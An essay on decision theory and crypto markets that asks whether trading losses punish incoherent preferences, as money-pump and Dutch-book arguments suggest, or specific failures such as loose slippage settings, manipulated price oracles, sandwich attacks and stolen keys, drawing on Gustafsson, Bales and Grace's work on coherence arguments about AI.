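# Do crypto market losses punish incoherent preferences or narrow incompetence?

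## Coherent preferences, money pumps and trading on a blockchain

Coherence arguments come from decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices should follow from its beliefs and desires. They start from the possibility of exploiting an agent whose preferences fail to fit together in a certain way, through a series of trades that are each attractive on their own but together leave the agent worse off by its own standards. Philosophers and economists developed these arguments with imaginary bookmakers and traders. In crypto markets, real people and programs search constantly for anyone who will accept a bad trade, and those who accept one lose large sums. It is an open question whether those losses are the punishment that coherence arguments describe or a punishment for something else.

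Suppose a trader prefers token A to token B, B to C, and C to A. She holds A, pays a small fee to swap it for C, pays again to swap C for B, and pays a third time to get A back. She made no mistake in any single trade, but lost three fees because her preferences form a cycle. In a real case, by contrast, the loss did not depend on the victim's preferences. On January 30, 2024, thieves took about $150 million in cryptocurrency from one victim. A U.S. Secret Service complaint, reported by KrebsOnSecurity (2025), traces the theft to a password stolen from the victim's online password manager. KrebsOnSecurity connects it to the 2022 breach of the password manager LastPass, which says it has seen no definitive proof of a link. Either way, someone with coherent preferences and the same leaked password would have lost the same money.

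### What makes preferences coherent

An agent prefers A to B if it considers A more desirable or more worth choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers treat preferences as judgments that explain choices, while many economists identify them with the choices themselves. This disagreement matters when the only evidence is a record of trades.

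Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, rests on four conditions. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange. If the person still cannot rank the two when the apple is made slightly worse, they have a gap in their ranking rather than being indifferent.

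Transitivity means that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. Cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) are the clearest violation.

Independence requires that an agent that prefers L to M also prefer a coin flip between L and some third thing to a coin flip between M and that same third thing, since the third thing is common to both. People often violate this condition. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online tutorial, adapts an example from the economist Maurice Allais. Most subjects prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most subjects in a separate group prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. But the second choice is equivalent to flipping a coin to decide whether the player gets nothing or faces the first choice, so anyone who has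 both preferences violates independence.

Continuity, the last condition, rules out infinite differences in value. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s what follows from conditions of this kind. If an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy them, there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

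EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability that gamble L ends in outcome O₁, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4.

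Preferences are coherent if some utility function represents them in this way. The conditions don't limit what an agent can want. An agent that wants to give all its money away can be coherent. So can a very cautious one, because utility isn't money, and the second million may be worth far less to someone than the first. Neither heavy losses nor wealth is therefore enough to show whether a trader's preferences are coherent.

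### A money pump and a Dutch book

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with but less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an example set in 1955. A job candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000, and can switch to contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, or contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers C to A because it pays much more. He also prefers B to C and A to B, because each step up in rank brings more prestige for only a little less money. The dean charges $20 per switch, so the candidate loses $60 by going from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. If the loss doesn't change his preferences, the dean can repeat the cycle. A hundred rounds would cost the candidate $6,000, more than the salary on contract A.

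The candidate has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that some available alternative is better by his own preferences, whatever happens. Here, that alternative was to refuse every offer.

This version only works on someone who judges each offer without considering later ones. Suppose the candidate knows that exactly three offers are coming and reasons backward from the last. At the third, he would pay to trade B for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with A and less money, and he prefers C to that. So he accepts the first offer, refuses the second and keeps C.

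Gustafsson answers by rearranging the offers. The dean first asks for a small payment to go away. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer to trade B for A, and if he refuses that too, to trade C for A. The candidate again reasons backward from the last offer, where he would give up A for C. At the second offer, he is therefore choosing between B and C, and he would take B. At the first, he is choosing between B and keeping A at a small cost, and he prefers A even at that cost. So he pays to keep A, although he knows the whole scheme and could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

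Violations of independence lead to the same kind of loss. In Arbital's version, a player with the Allais preferences faces a coin flip. On heads they get nothing, and on tails they get either a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million, depending on a switch that starts on the certain million. Before the flip, the player pays a penny to move the switch, because they prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. When the coin lands tails, they pay another penny to move it back, because they prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million.

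The equivalent for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a gambler believes a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 on tails. A bookmaker sells him both for $1.30. Exactly one ticket pays out, so he loses 30 cents however the coin lands.

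Giving a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails is obviously incoherent, but other inconsistencies are harder to spot. Arbital describes someone who prices a ticket on event Q at 60 cents, a ticket on R at 70 cents (with a refund if Q doesn't happen), and a ticket on both at 20 cents. Each price looks sensible alone, but the third should be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents. An opponent who sells ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third makes at least $1 whatever happens.

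Betting prices that violate the axioms of probability always allow a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a loss, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, while prices that obey the axioms do not, at least under suitable restrictions on the bets.

Neither argument implies that anyone will lose money. *Money-Pump Arguments* states that it does not aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an incoherent agent may never meet a clever bookmaker, or may refuse to bet. Both arguments show that such an agent can be exploited, but whether the agent loses money depends on who else is in the market and what they can find out.

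### How trading on a blockchain works

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, kept by a network of computers, that participants can add to but not rewrite. Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, the best known, also run smart contracts, which are programs that hold assets and move them according to fixed rules. Exchanges and lending services made of smart contracts are called decentralized finance, or DeFi.

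*SoK* (2021), a survey of DeFi, explains that before a trade on such an exchange takes effect, computers on the network pass it around and hold it in a waiting area called the mempool. On Ethereum, participants called validators then decide which transactions go into the next batch and in what order, and traders bid for a good place with fees. Others can read a trade while it is pending. Ethereum's documentation page *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* describes bots that copy a stranger's pending transaction, substitute their operator's address, check that the copy would make a profit, and submit it with a higher fee so that it runs first. Other bots carry out sandwich attacks, in which they buy just before a visible pending purchase and sell just after it, so that the buyer pays more.

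Settlement on a blockchain is final. According to the documentation of Uniswap, a decentralized exchange on Ethereum, no party can pause its core contracts or reverse a trade. Smart contracts also cannot access data outside the blockchain on their own. A lending contract that needs the dollar price of a token gets it from an oracle, a service that supplies outside data. If the oracle's price is wrong, the contract will still lend based on it.

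Most stock exchanges match buyers with sellers. Uniswap uses an automated market maker (AMM) instead, a program that holds reserves of two tokens and quotes prices by a fixed formula. If the reserves are x and y, a trade has to leave their product unchanged, apart from fees:

x × y = k

If a pool holds 100 coins and 10,000 dollar tokens, k is 1,000,000 and the going price is $100 a coin. A buyer who takes one coin leaves 99, so the pool's dollar tokens must rise to 1,000,000 / 99, or 10,101.01, and the coin costs $101.01. According to RareSkills, a site for blockchain developers, the second version of Uniswap also charges a 0.3% fee on the token the trader deposits. With that fee, the coin costs $101.31.

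Bigger orders get worse prices. Twenty coins would cost $2,500 before the fee, or $125 each. The formula sets a price for almost any order, and no human dealer checks whether the buyer meant to place it. A buyer could pay $990,000 for 99 of the 100 coins, which would be worth $9,900 at the going price.

Traders can protect themselves by setting a slippage tolerance, which limits how much worse than the quote the price can get before the trade fails. With a tolerance of 1%, the buyer of one coin will pay a little over $102 at most. If someone else buys a coin first, the next one costs about $103 and the order fails. Uniswap's *How to Minimize Slippage on Your Swaps* (2025) explains that small price movements cause trades to fail if the tolerance is low, but with a high tolerance the trader may pay far more than the quote.

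The trader with cyclic preferences could lose money here without meeting anyone like the dean. Suppose three pools connect tokens A, B and C at consistent prices, and her trades are too small to move them. Each swap costs her 0.3%, so one trip round the cycle costs about 0.9% of her holding, and a hundred trips cost about 59%. The money goes to the people who deposited the reserves, and they don't need to know anything about her preferences.

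### Why these markets look like a test

*SoK* lists "permissionless" as one of DeFi's defining properties, meaning that anyone, including a program, can use a service and no third party can block them. An exploiter needs no license to trade against a stranger, and often needs only the information in the public record. If incoherent preferences are worth exploiting anywhere, DeFi should be a good place to look for that exploitation.

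Few rules protect traders who lose money. In the United States, a bill on the structure of crypto markets had not become law by late October 2026. The identity-verification company Sumsub (2026) notes that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, had begun work on rules for retail trades that involve borrowing, but had left out ordinary spot trading. Britain plans to apply authorization and conduct rules to DeFi platforms under a regime that begins in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. FCA Plans to Bar Retail DeFi Trades Through Regulated Exchanges* (2026).

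The security firm Blockaid counted 212 exploits in the first half of 2026, with losses of about $1.1 billion, according to the crypto news outlet Unchained. Compromised credentials, keys and infrastructure accounted for about 74% of the stolen funds. Those losses look much more like the leaked password than the professor's contracts. But Blockaid counted thefts and hacks, and the victim of a money pump agrees to every trade, so the count would miss a trader who went round a preference cycle all year.

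There are three main views of what these losses punish and what the markets select for. The first is that exploitation pushes agents toward coherent preferences, because an agent that keeps losing things it values has a reason to change. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) calls this a "coherence force", though perhaps often too weak to matter. The second is that crypto losses punish narrow incompetence, meaning specific failures of information, speed, settings, input checking or security that cost money whatever the agent prefers. The third is that markets shift wealth toward traders with accurate beliefs, patience and strategies that grow wealth, whatever else those traders want.

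## The view that exploitation pushes agents toward coherent preferences

The AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky used the first of these views to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023) sets out the argument plainly in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. Any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can be exploited by some series of trades. Sophisticated agents will avoid this, so they will act as if they maximize expected utility. The same reasoning applies to a human trader or a simple trading program, as long as it has preferences and can lose things it wants.

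### The argument from waste

Yudkowsky's Arbital tutorial begins with behavior that is wasteful whatever the agent's tastes. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She now has five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. We can see that she should have refused every trade without knowing how much she likes apples. She gave four apples for each orange, then got only two apples for one orange and three for another. If she had stuck to any single exchange rate, she would have turned down at least one of those trades.

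Yudkowsky makes the same point about a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child but refuses to pay $100,000 for a dialysis machine that saves three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. Small rounding problems aside, to save the most lives he must act as if he puts a single price on a life, even if he finds the idea repugnant and never thinks of a number.

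Adding uncertainty extends the argument from prices to probabilities and expected utility. Yudkowsky admits that his examples are "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", not proofs. He refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for an actual coherence theorem.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson instead aims to establish what rationality requires. He offers a money pump for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. He insists that the victim know every offer in advance, because losing to someone who knows more need not be irrational. His victims therefore lose only because of their preferences. In one version, an agent with cyclic preferences pays more than $1 million at the outset to keep what it already had, provided that gaining or losing a little money doesn't disturb the cycle. Because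 Gustafsson holds that rationality doesn't depend on luck, he considers an agent's preferences irrational if some possible situation would force it to pay for nothing, even if that situation never arises.

Katja Grace makes a more cautious claim about what will happen. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, she describes three ways the pressure could work: agents may reform their own preferences, the people or processes that produce agents may make them more coherent, and coherent agents may outcompete the others. In a market, for example, a trader might notice the fees, a developer might repair a bot, or a bot might run out of money.

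Grace lists conditions that must hold for the prospect of loss to make an agent change its own preferences. The agent has to detect the incoherence, which may be hard because it lies in the relation between many preferences. The realistic chance of loss has to be large enough to make the problem a priority. The agent must also be able to alter its preferences, and the loss must prompt it to do so. It could instead conclude that losing the money was fine, since each trade was good.

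Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. If an agent's preferences are incoherent, it would accept some series of trades that costs it something it values and gives it nothing in return.
2. The agent will meet such trades often enough for the losses to matter.
3. The agent, or whoever builds or selects it, will respond to the losses.
4. The response will be to make the agent's preferences more coherent.

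The second premise seems to hold in crypto markets. The dean in Gustafsson's story had to learn the candidate's preferences from "a little birdie". On a public blockchain, a program can read a stranger's past trades, and automated counterparties constantly search for value they can extract. Incoherence that costs a person nothing in ordinary life might become expensive there, if anyone finds it worth looking for.

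The view doesn't require perfect coherence, and Yudkowsky accepts that achieving it usually takes too much computation. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that strong enough optimization should remove the violations that humans could easily predict, leaving agents whose remaining violations we can't foresee. On this account, a trader needs to be coherent enough that no counterparty can reliably exploit its incoherence. The coherence required depends on the competition, because a preference cycle that is safe among casual traders might be ruinous among fast programs with good records.

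Grace thinks an agent that looks coherent but is incoherent inside still faces pressure to change. In Omohundro's example, which the tutorial borrows, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides, even if nobody tries to profit from their preferences.

### What the theorems establish

The first premise is not a theorem, though people often treat it as one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the four conditions to a utility function, but it does not involve trades or losses. Neither does the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives both a utility function and probabilities from an agent's preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences. Wald's theorem comes closest to supporting the premise. It shows that a policy,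 meaning a plan for what to do after each possible observation, escapes domination only if it maximizes expected utility under some assignment of probabilities. However, it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, so the case for those two conditions has to rest on money pumps.

The simple pump from the previous section, in which the agent pays at every step, rules out cycles of strict preference but not all intransitive preferences. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. If taste is all she cares about, she is indifferent between one and two and between two and three, so her preferences aren't transitive. But they don't form a cycle of strict preference, and she won't pay to swap a cup for one that tastes the same.

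Gustafsson has a way to catch her. Suppose a three-way random draw decides how many lumps she gets, and she can hold one of three tickets:

| Ticket | First result | Second result | Third result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Y | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Z | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

Ticket X gives her a cup she prefers to Y's on the first result and an equally good one on the others, so she should prefer X to Y. By the same reasoning, she should prefer Y to Z and Z to X. Her indifference has led to cyclic preferences, which an exploiter can use as a money pump. This argument relies on the principle that she should prefer a ticket that is better on one result and no worse on any other, which is hard to deny.

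So money pumps can handle indifference, but they have much more trouble with an agent that cannot compare two options at all. This matters because *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on completeness in its arguments for full transitivity, the standard version of independence, and continuity. If the pump for completeness fails, much of the rest is in doubt, although the case against cyclic preferences survives.

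Bales points out that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or one far smaller. That may be foolish, but each payment reduces the agent's risk, so it doesn't suffer a sure loss. Bales also doubts that anyone could easily profit from such an agent. A swindler who promises infinite value for £100 would have to persuade the agent that he isn't lying and that there is no better use for the money. Defenders of the view could give up continuity and still predict that agents will come to satisfy the other three conditions.

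### An agent that cannot compare

Suppose a collector owns a digital artwork A and can't rank it against another, B. Taking a dollar or two off the value of either doesn't help her decide. She might swap A for B, since she doesn't prefer A. She might then pay $1 to swap B for A, since she doesn't prefer B to A minus $1. She would then have A again and be a dollar poorer.

The collector does not have to make either swap, and Gustafsson accepts that this is a poor scheme for an exploiter. The collector may stop after the first swap, and then the exploiter has only traded one artwork for another.

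She can also protect herself completely by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She turned down A when she swapped it for B, so she refuses A minus $1 and keeps B. She loses nothing by her own standards, because she doesn't prefer A minus $1 to B.

The rule never makes her refuse a swap that she wants, as long as the preferences she does have are stable and transitive and she can decline any offer. Suppose it did. She holds B and wants C, but the rule forbids C because she once turned down something she likes more, D. She then prefers D to C and C to B, so she prefers D to B. At some earlier point, she must have given up or refused D and held on to something worse, and neither her preferences nor the rule would have led her to do that. In a market where she can always decline, she doesn't even need to know what offers are coming. (If she can't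 always decline, she has to think ahead to avoid being left with only bad options.)

Gustafsson has a better scheme, which he calls the Precaution Money Pump. The exploiter makes the collector up to four offers, and she knows all of them beforehand:

1. Pay $1 and leave with A.
2. Pay $2 and leave with A.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B minus $1.

Each offer comes only if she refuses the one before, and if she refuses all four she keeps A for free. Reasoning backward, she might accept or refuse the fourth, since she can't rank A against B minus $1. She should accept the third, because refusing it could leave her with B minus $1 and couldn't get her anything she prefers to B. She might accept or refuse the second, since she can't rank A minus $2 against B. She therefore accepts the first offer and pays the dollar, because refusing could cost her $2 and can't lead to anything she prefers to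 A minus $1.

The rule blocks this scheme too. If she has refused to pay $1 to keep A, she won't pay $2 for the same thing, and if she has refused B, she won't accept B minus $1. She ends up with A or B and pays nothing. Gustafsson considers a similar approach, in which an agent sticks to a plan unless it prefers to abandon it. He agrees that this approach would stop his pump if rationality required it, but he argues that rationality doesn't. By the fourth offer, B is no longer available, and he sees no reason why an option she can no longer have should count against B minus $1.

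That objection is serious if the question is what rationality demands, but it matters less for predicting what traders will do. The rule saves the collector money, so she has a reason to adopt it even if no philosopher can justify each refusal, and a developer could build it into a trading program that keeps a list of past options. Bales notes that the philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that no exploitability argument for completeness works for predicting how artificial agents will behave. Bales suspects that one does work for his own purpose of modeling their behavior, but he leaves the matter open.

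The collector has a gap in her ranking of A and B, and nothing in her preferences stops her from declining to swap one for the other. A defender of the coherence argument might reply that an agent with no preference between A and B won't object to a swap, so an exploiter can move the agent in whichever direction completes the pump. But this reply treats the gap in her ranking as indifference.

A better reply is that the rule amounts to coherence but takes more work to follow. The collector has to remember every option she has turned down, while a coherent trader only has to compare two numbers. If she has one or two gaps in her preferences, she will also behave almost exactly like someone who maximizes expected utility. With many gaps, though, she might behave quite differently, since her choice between the same two artworks could depend on what she was offered last month. Avoiding exploitation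 isn't impressive in itself, because a rock can't be exploited either, but the collector also takes every swap that she prefers.

### Passing up free money

The collector may have another weakness. Suppose she refuses to trade one coin for one token or one token for two coins, because she can't compare coins and tokens at anything near those rates. Accepting both trades would have left her a coin richer. A trader who valued coins and tokens at a consistent rate would have accepted at least one. But no one has pumped the collector or taken anything from her.

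An agent that nobody can pump therefore may not have a utility function. The argument must also assume that the agent doesn't pass up sure gains, and groups often do. Imagine that Ana and Ben run a fund in which each has a separate account and can veto any trade. The fund can't be pumped, because each partner vetoes any trade that hurts them. One offer would take a dollar from Ana and give Ben two coins. Another would give Ana three dollars and take two coins from Ben. Ana vetoes the first and Ben vetoes the second, although accepting both would have left Ana two dollars better off and Ben no worse off.

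Defenders of the view can grant all this and answer that capable partners who want money would find a way to get it. Ana and Ben could accept both offers, and Ana could pay Ben a dollar in compensation. This answer seems right for two people who can talk and trust each other to pay, but it is less convincing for a market of thousands of strangers, where side deals are difficult.

Gustafsson warns against treating a missed gain as proof of bad preferences. He imagines an endless series of offers, each adding more money. The agent can leave with its winnings at any point, but if it accepts every offer, it must return everything and pay extra. Wherever it stops, it passes up a larger sum that it could certainly have had, even though there is nothing wrong with preferring more money to less. Real markets don't make infinitely many offers, so this is mainly a problem for the theory. In practice,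 it matters more that a missed gain needn't profit an exploiter. If the collector suffers for her missing coin, it is because she competes with traders who pick up such gains and grow richer. This is Grace's third route, and it doesn't involve exploitation.

### Whether exploitation changes preferences

Bales also doubts the argument for a broader reason. Even where incoherence is exploitable, removing it may not be worthwhile. Many company boards decide by majority vote. If two of three members prefer X to Y, a different pair prefer Y to Z, and a third pair prefer Z to X, the board has cyclic preferences even though every member is coherent. Companies still use majority votes despite harsh competition, so presumably the cycles rarely do much harm, or voting brings benefits that outweigh it. AI Impacts gives an example where incoherence is more harmful, a company that goes through three chief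 executives with different priorities and wastes effort starting and cancelling projects. That company suffers from its changing priorities even if nobody exploits it.

Bales argues that immunity to money pumps is less beneficial than it looks. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to offer. If the agent's cyclic preferences involve a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. An exploiter who can't use a money pump can also try something else. Even perfectly coherent preferences don't protect an agent from fraudsters who use false information or investors who profit from knowing more than the people they trade with.

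Coherence takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as learning how financial markets work. Maximizing expected utility over a detailed picture of the world is also computationally intractable, so a real agent has to simplify or approximate. Coherence would have another drawback for an AI system that designs its own successor. If the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a coherent successor must lack at least one of those preferences. The successor might pay to get A instead of C, which the original system would regard as paying for something worse.

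The crypto premise partly answers this, because an exploiter needs less luck to learn what a trader prefers when programs can study the trader's record and test offers cheaply. Bales himself suggests that exploiters could do more damage to an AI system if they had its source code. He also accepts a weaker version of the view, that exploitation will push AI systems closer to expected-utility maximization, especially in situations that they meet often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This is close to the claim that agents need only be coherent enough that nobody can rely on their incoherence. But the premise doesn't rule out other ways to take a trader's money, and a thief who can steal a password has little reason to study the trader's preferences.

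Bales's last objection is that coherence alone predicts nothing, because any behavior maximizes some utility function if we have enough freedom to describe what the agent wants. A trader who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get an apple back looks incoherent, but she may have wanted a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two, and thought each swap worth a penny. Grace agrees, but expects agents that become more coherent to keep roughly the preferences they had. If a creature is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, she thinks it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a taste for some strange sequence of swaps. This seems reasonable for traders, most of whom want money for ordinary purposes, but it is an assumption about what they want that coherence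 arguments don't supply.

The fourth premise is the weakest. If a trader who has lost money to a cycle revises her preferences, the view is right about her, whichever preference she gives up. Gustafsson similarly says that when agents escape a pump by changing their preferences, the escape supports the argument, since it suggests that something was wrong with their earlier preferences. But the trader could also stop trading with that counterparty, leave the market, or adopt a rule like the collector's. Any of these would end her losses without making her preferences more coherent.

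### What the view predicts

If exploitation in crypto markets punishes incoherence, people or programs with cyclic preferences should lose more than others with the same information, speed and security. They should repeatedly trade their way back to what they held before, minus fees. Their losses should fall once their preferences are no longer cyclic, even if nothing else about them changes. Stronger passwords and tighter slippage settings shouldn't be enough to stop the losses.

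On Grace's weaker version, the effect might be too small to notice except where traders lose enough to care and can see what is wrong. The idea that agents need only be coherent enough makes the view harder to test, because experienced traders may already have dropped any cyclic preferences that others could exploit. Finding that none of them lose money through such preferences would fit both this view and the claim that nobody exploits cyclic preferences at all. Newcomers and newly launched trading programs make a better test, since the market hasn't yet had time to correct them. If they have cyclic preferences and exploiters are constantly searching for them, some should be losing money this way.

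## The view that crypto losses punish specific failures of skill and security

A newcomer who loses money in crypto might have cyclic preferences, a weak password or both, and the loss alone doesn't show which caused it. The second view is that crypto markets punish narrow incompetence, and that traders nearly always lose money because they didn't know something, acted too slowly, chose a bad setting, relied on a false price or failed to protect their accounts.

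### Changing one thing at a time

We can try to separate the two explanations by changing one thing about the loser at a time. First, we give her coherent preferences but keep her information, speed, settings and code the same. If she would still lose, her incoherence wasn't necessary for the loss. Then we restore her cyclic preferences and repair the specific failure. If the loss disappears, her incoherence wasn't sufficient for it either.

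Someone with a leaked password would lose her money even if her preferences were coherent, and changing the password would be enough to protect it. By contrast, the trader who pays three fees to get back to token A loses money because her preferences are cyclic. If they were coherent, she would have no reason to complete the cycle. A stronger password or a faster connection wouldn't help her, because each swap went exactly as she wanted.

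Some losses require both incoherent preferences and narrow incompetence. The dean could charge a job candidate $20 for each change of contract only because the candidate's preferences were incoherent, and the dean probably wouldn't have found the right offers if the candidate had hidden those preferences. It would be arbitrary to blame only one of the two faults for such a loss.

The result also depends on which coherent preferences we give the loser. An agent that only wants to hold dollars is coherent and will never lose money by swapping tokens, but only because it never swaps them. A fair test compares the loser with someone who wants roughly the same things, including the trade itself. The repair should be just as limited. If it includes a rule against returning to a token at a worse price, it will also stop a money pump, and we will learn nothing about the password.

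Coherence arguments concern trades that an agent accepts, so a defender of them could fairly object that theft is irrelevant. Stolen passwords and keys account for some of the largest losses in crypto, but they reveal the least about preferences because the victim doesn't choose anything. Cases in which the victim agrees to the trade that costs her money are more interesting.

### A sandwich attack in numbers

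In a sandwich attack, the victim agrees to a trade but reveals it too early. Suppose an AMM pool holds 100 ETH, Ethereum's own currency, and 200,000 USDC, a token designed to be worth one dollar. The price is $2,000 per ETH, and the product of the two reserves is 20,000,000. For simplicity, assume the pool charges no fee.

A buyer wants to spend 10,000 USDC on ETH. If nobody interferes, the pool's USDC rises to 210,000, its ETH falls to 95.24, and she gets 4.76 ETH. Her slippage tolerance is 5%, so she will accept as little as 4.52 ETH. While her order is pending, a bot reads it and calculates how much ETH it can buy ahead of her without reducing the amount she gets below that minimum.

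| Step | USDC in the pool | ETH in the pool | What the trader receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 200,000 | 100.00 | |
| The attacker spends about 5,320 USDC | 205,322 | 97.41 | 2.59 ETH |
| The buyer spends 10,000 USDC | 215,322 | 92.88 | 4.52 ETH |
| The attacker sells 2.59 ETH | 209,476 | 95.48 | 5,846 USDC |

The attacker gains about 520 USDC. The buyer gets 0.24 ETH less than she otherwise would have, worth about the same amount at the pool's final price of nearly $2,200. If the pool charged the usual 0.3%, the attacker would pay about $34 in fees and still make a good profit.

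The attacker needed to know the pool's two reserves, the size of the order and the least the buyer would accept, but not how she ranks ETH against other tokens. A buyer with perfectly coherent preferences who placed the same order would also have received 4.52 ETH. She might have had a good reason for the wide tolerance if a failed trade would have cost her more than $500.

Now suppose the buyer has cyclic preferences over ETH and two other tokens, but keeps her order private. *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) describes services that send transactions to the people who assemble the batches without broadcasting them to the network. If the order stays private, the bot can't buy ahead of it, and she gets her 4.76 ETH. She loses nothing to a sandwich, though she may still waste money on fees as she goes round her cycle.

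The buyer's 5% tolerance means she agreed in advance to accept as little as 4.52 ETH, so she presumably prefers 4.52 ETH to 10,000 USDC. She also prefers 4.76 ETH to 4.52. These two preferences are consistent, but she can still get the worse result if someone acts between her quote and her trade.

### Loose settings and slow quotes

A tighter tolerance would have helped the buyer too. At 1%, an attacker could make at most about $105 from the same order before fees. At 0.1%, the maximum is about $10, and the attacker would still have to pay for its place ahead of her. Changing this one number would cut her loss by about 98%, with no change in her preferences. The trade would be more likely to fail, though, so the best setting depends on how much she minds trying again.

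Sometimes the person who loses the money didn't choose the setting that caused the loss. Aave is a lending service where people borrow against tokens they deposit as collateral. If the recorded value of the collateral falls too low, other users can repay part of the debt and take collateral in return, a process called liquidation. On March 10, 2026, a misconfigured Aave oracle triggered about $27 million of liquidations across 34 accounts, according to the blockchain data company Dune. Those borrowers would have been liquidated whether or not their preferences were coherent, and a correct setting would have protected them all.

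Speed matters to anyone who leaves an offer open. Suppose a dealer offers to buy ETH at $1,999 and sell it at $2,001 while it trades elsewhere at $2,000. She makes about $1 on each ordinary trade. Then the price elsewhere jumps to $2,020, and a faster trader buys one ETH from her at $2,001 before she can cancel the offer. She has lost $19, the profit from 19 ordinary trades. (An AMM loses money in the same way, because its price changes only when somebody trades with it.)

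A coherent dealer with the same slow connection would also lose the $19, and a dealer with cyclic preferences but a faster connection would cancel in time. Being slow isn't always a mistake, because fast equipment is expensive and a sensible dealer might instead widen the gap between her two prices and accept an occasional loss. Buying faster equipment may not fix the problem permanently either, since she has to be faster than the people who want to take her old price, and they can upgrade too.

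### False prices

If a lending contract takes its price for a token from a small AMM pool, anyone with enough money can change that price. Suppose a pool holds 100 coins and 10,000 dollar tokens, and the going price is $100. Buying 50 coins costs $10,000 and leaves 50 coins and 20,000 dollar tokens in the pool, which raises the going price to $400. If the lending contract reads the price at that moment, it will lend far too much against each coin, and the borrower can keep the loan and abandon the collateral.

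The attacker doesn't have to be rich. Zhou and colleagues describe flash loans, which let traders borrow very large sums within a single transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay by the end, the whole transaction fails, as if the loan had never happened.

The money usually belongs to depositors in the lending contract who had no part in the attack, and their preferences don't affect how much the contract lends. A contract that took its price from several large markets would have been much harder to exploit, even if every depositor had cyclic preferences.

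In 2021, a series of attacks came close to a real-life test of this comparison. On May 19, an attacker manipulated a price used by PancakeBunny, an investment service on another blockchain, and made $45 million. Zhou and colleagues report that within two weeks, attackers had exploited three copycats, Autoshark, MerlinLab and PancakeHunny, in a similar way. The projects had different names and customers, but attackers exploited a weakness they all shared. The test is imperfect because people who copy someone else's financial software may also share a certain carelessness, but we can explain the losses without supposing that they shared incoherent preferences.

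Zhou and colleagues take the two-week delay as a sign that attackers did not yet have automated tools to find and repeat such exploits. This matters for the first view, which depends on exploiters constantly searching for victims. In 2021, attackers apparently took days to find copies of a known flaw in public code, and a stranger's preference cycle is harder to spot. Their tools may have improved a great deal since.

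### Stolen keys and faulty code

A private key is a secret number that authorizes transfers from an account. The network accepts any transfer signed with the right key, whoever signs it.

Even careful owners can lose money this way. Coldcard, made by Coinkite, is a device for keeping keys safe. In the summer of 2026, attackers learned how it generated recovery phrases, the lists of words that restore access to a wallet. Fortune (2026) reports that they could then repeat the process on their own computers, guess many phrases and see which ones unlocked real wallets. They didn't need to touch a device or know who owned a wallet, let alone what the owner preferred. Coinkite advised customers who had generated phrases on its devices to move their funds as soon as possible.

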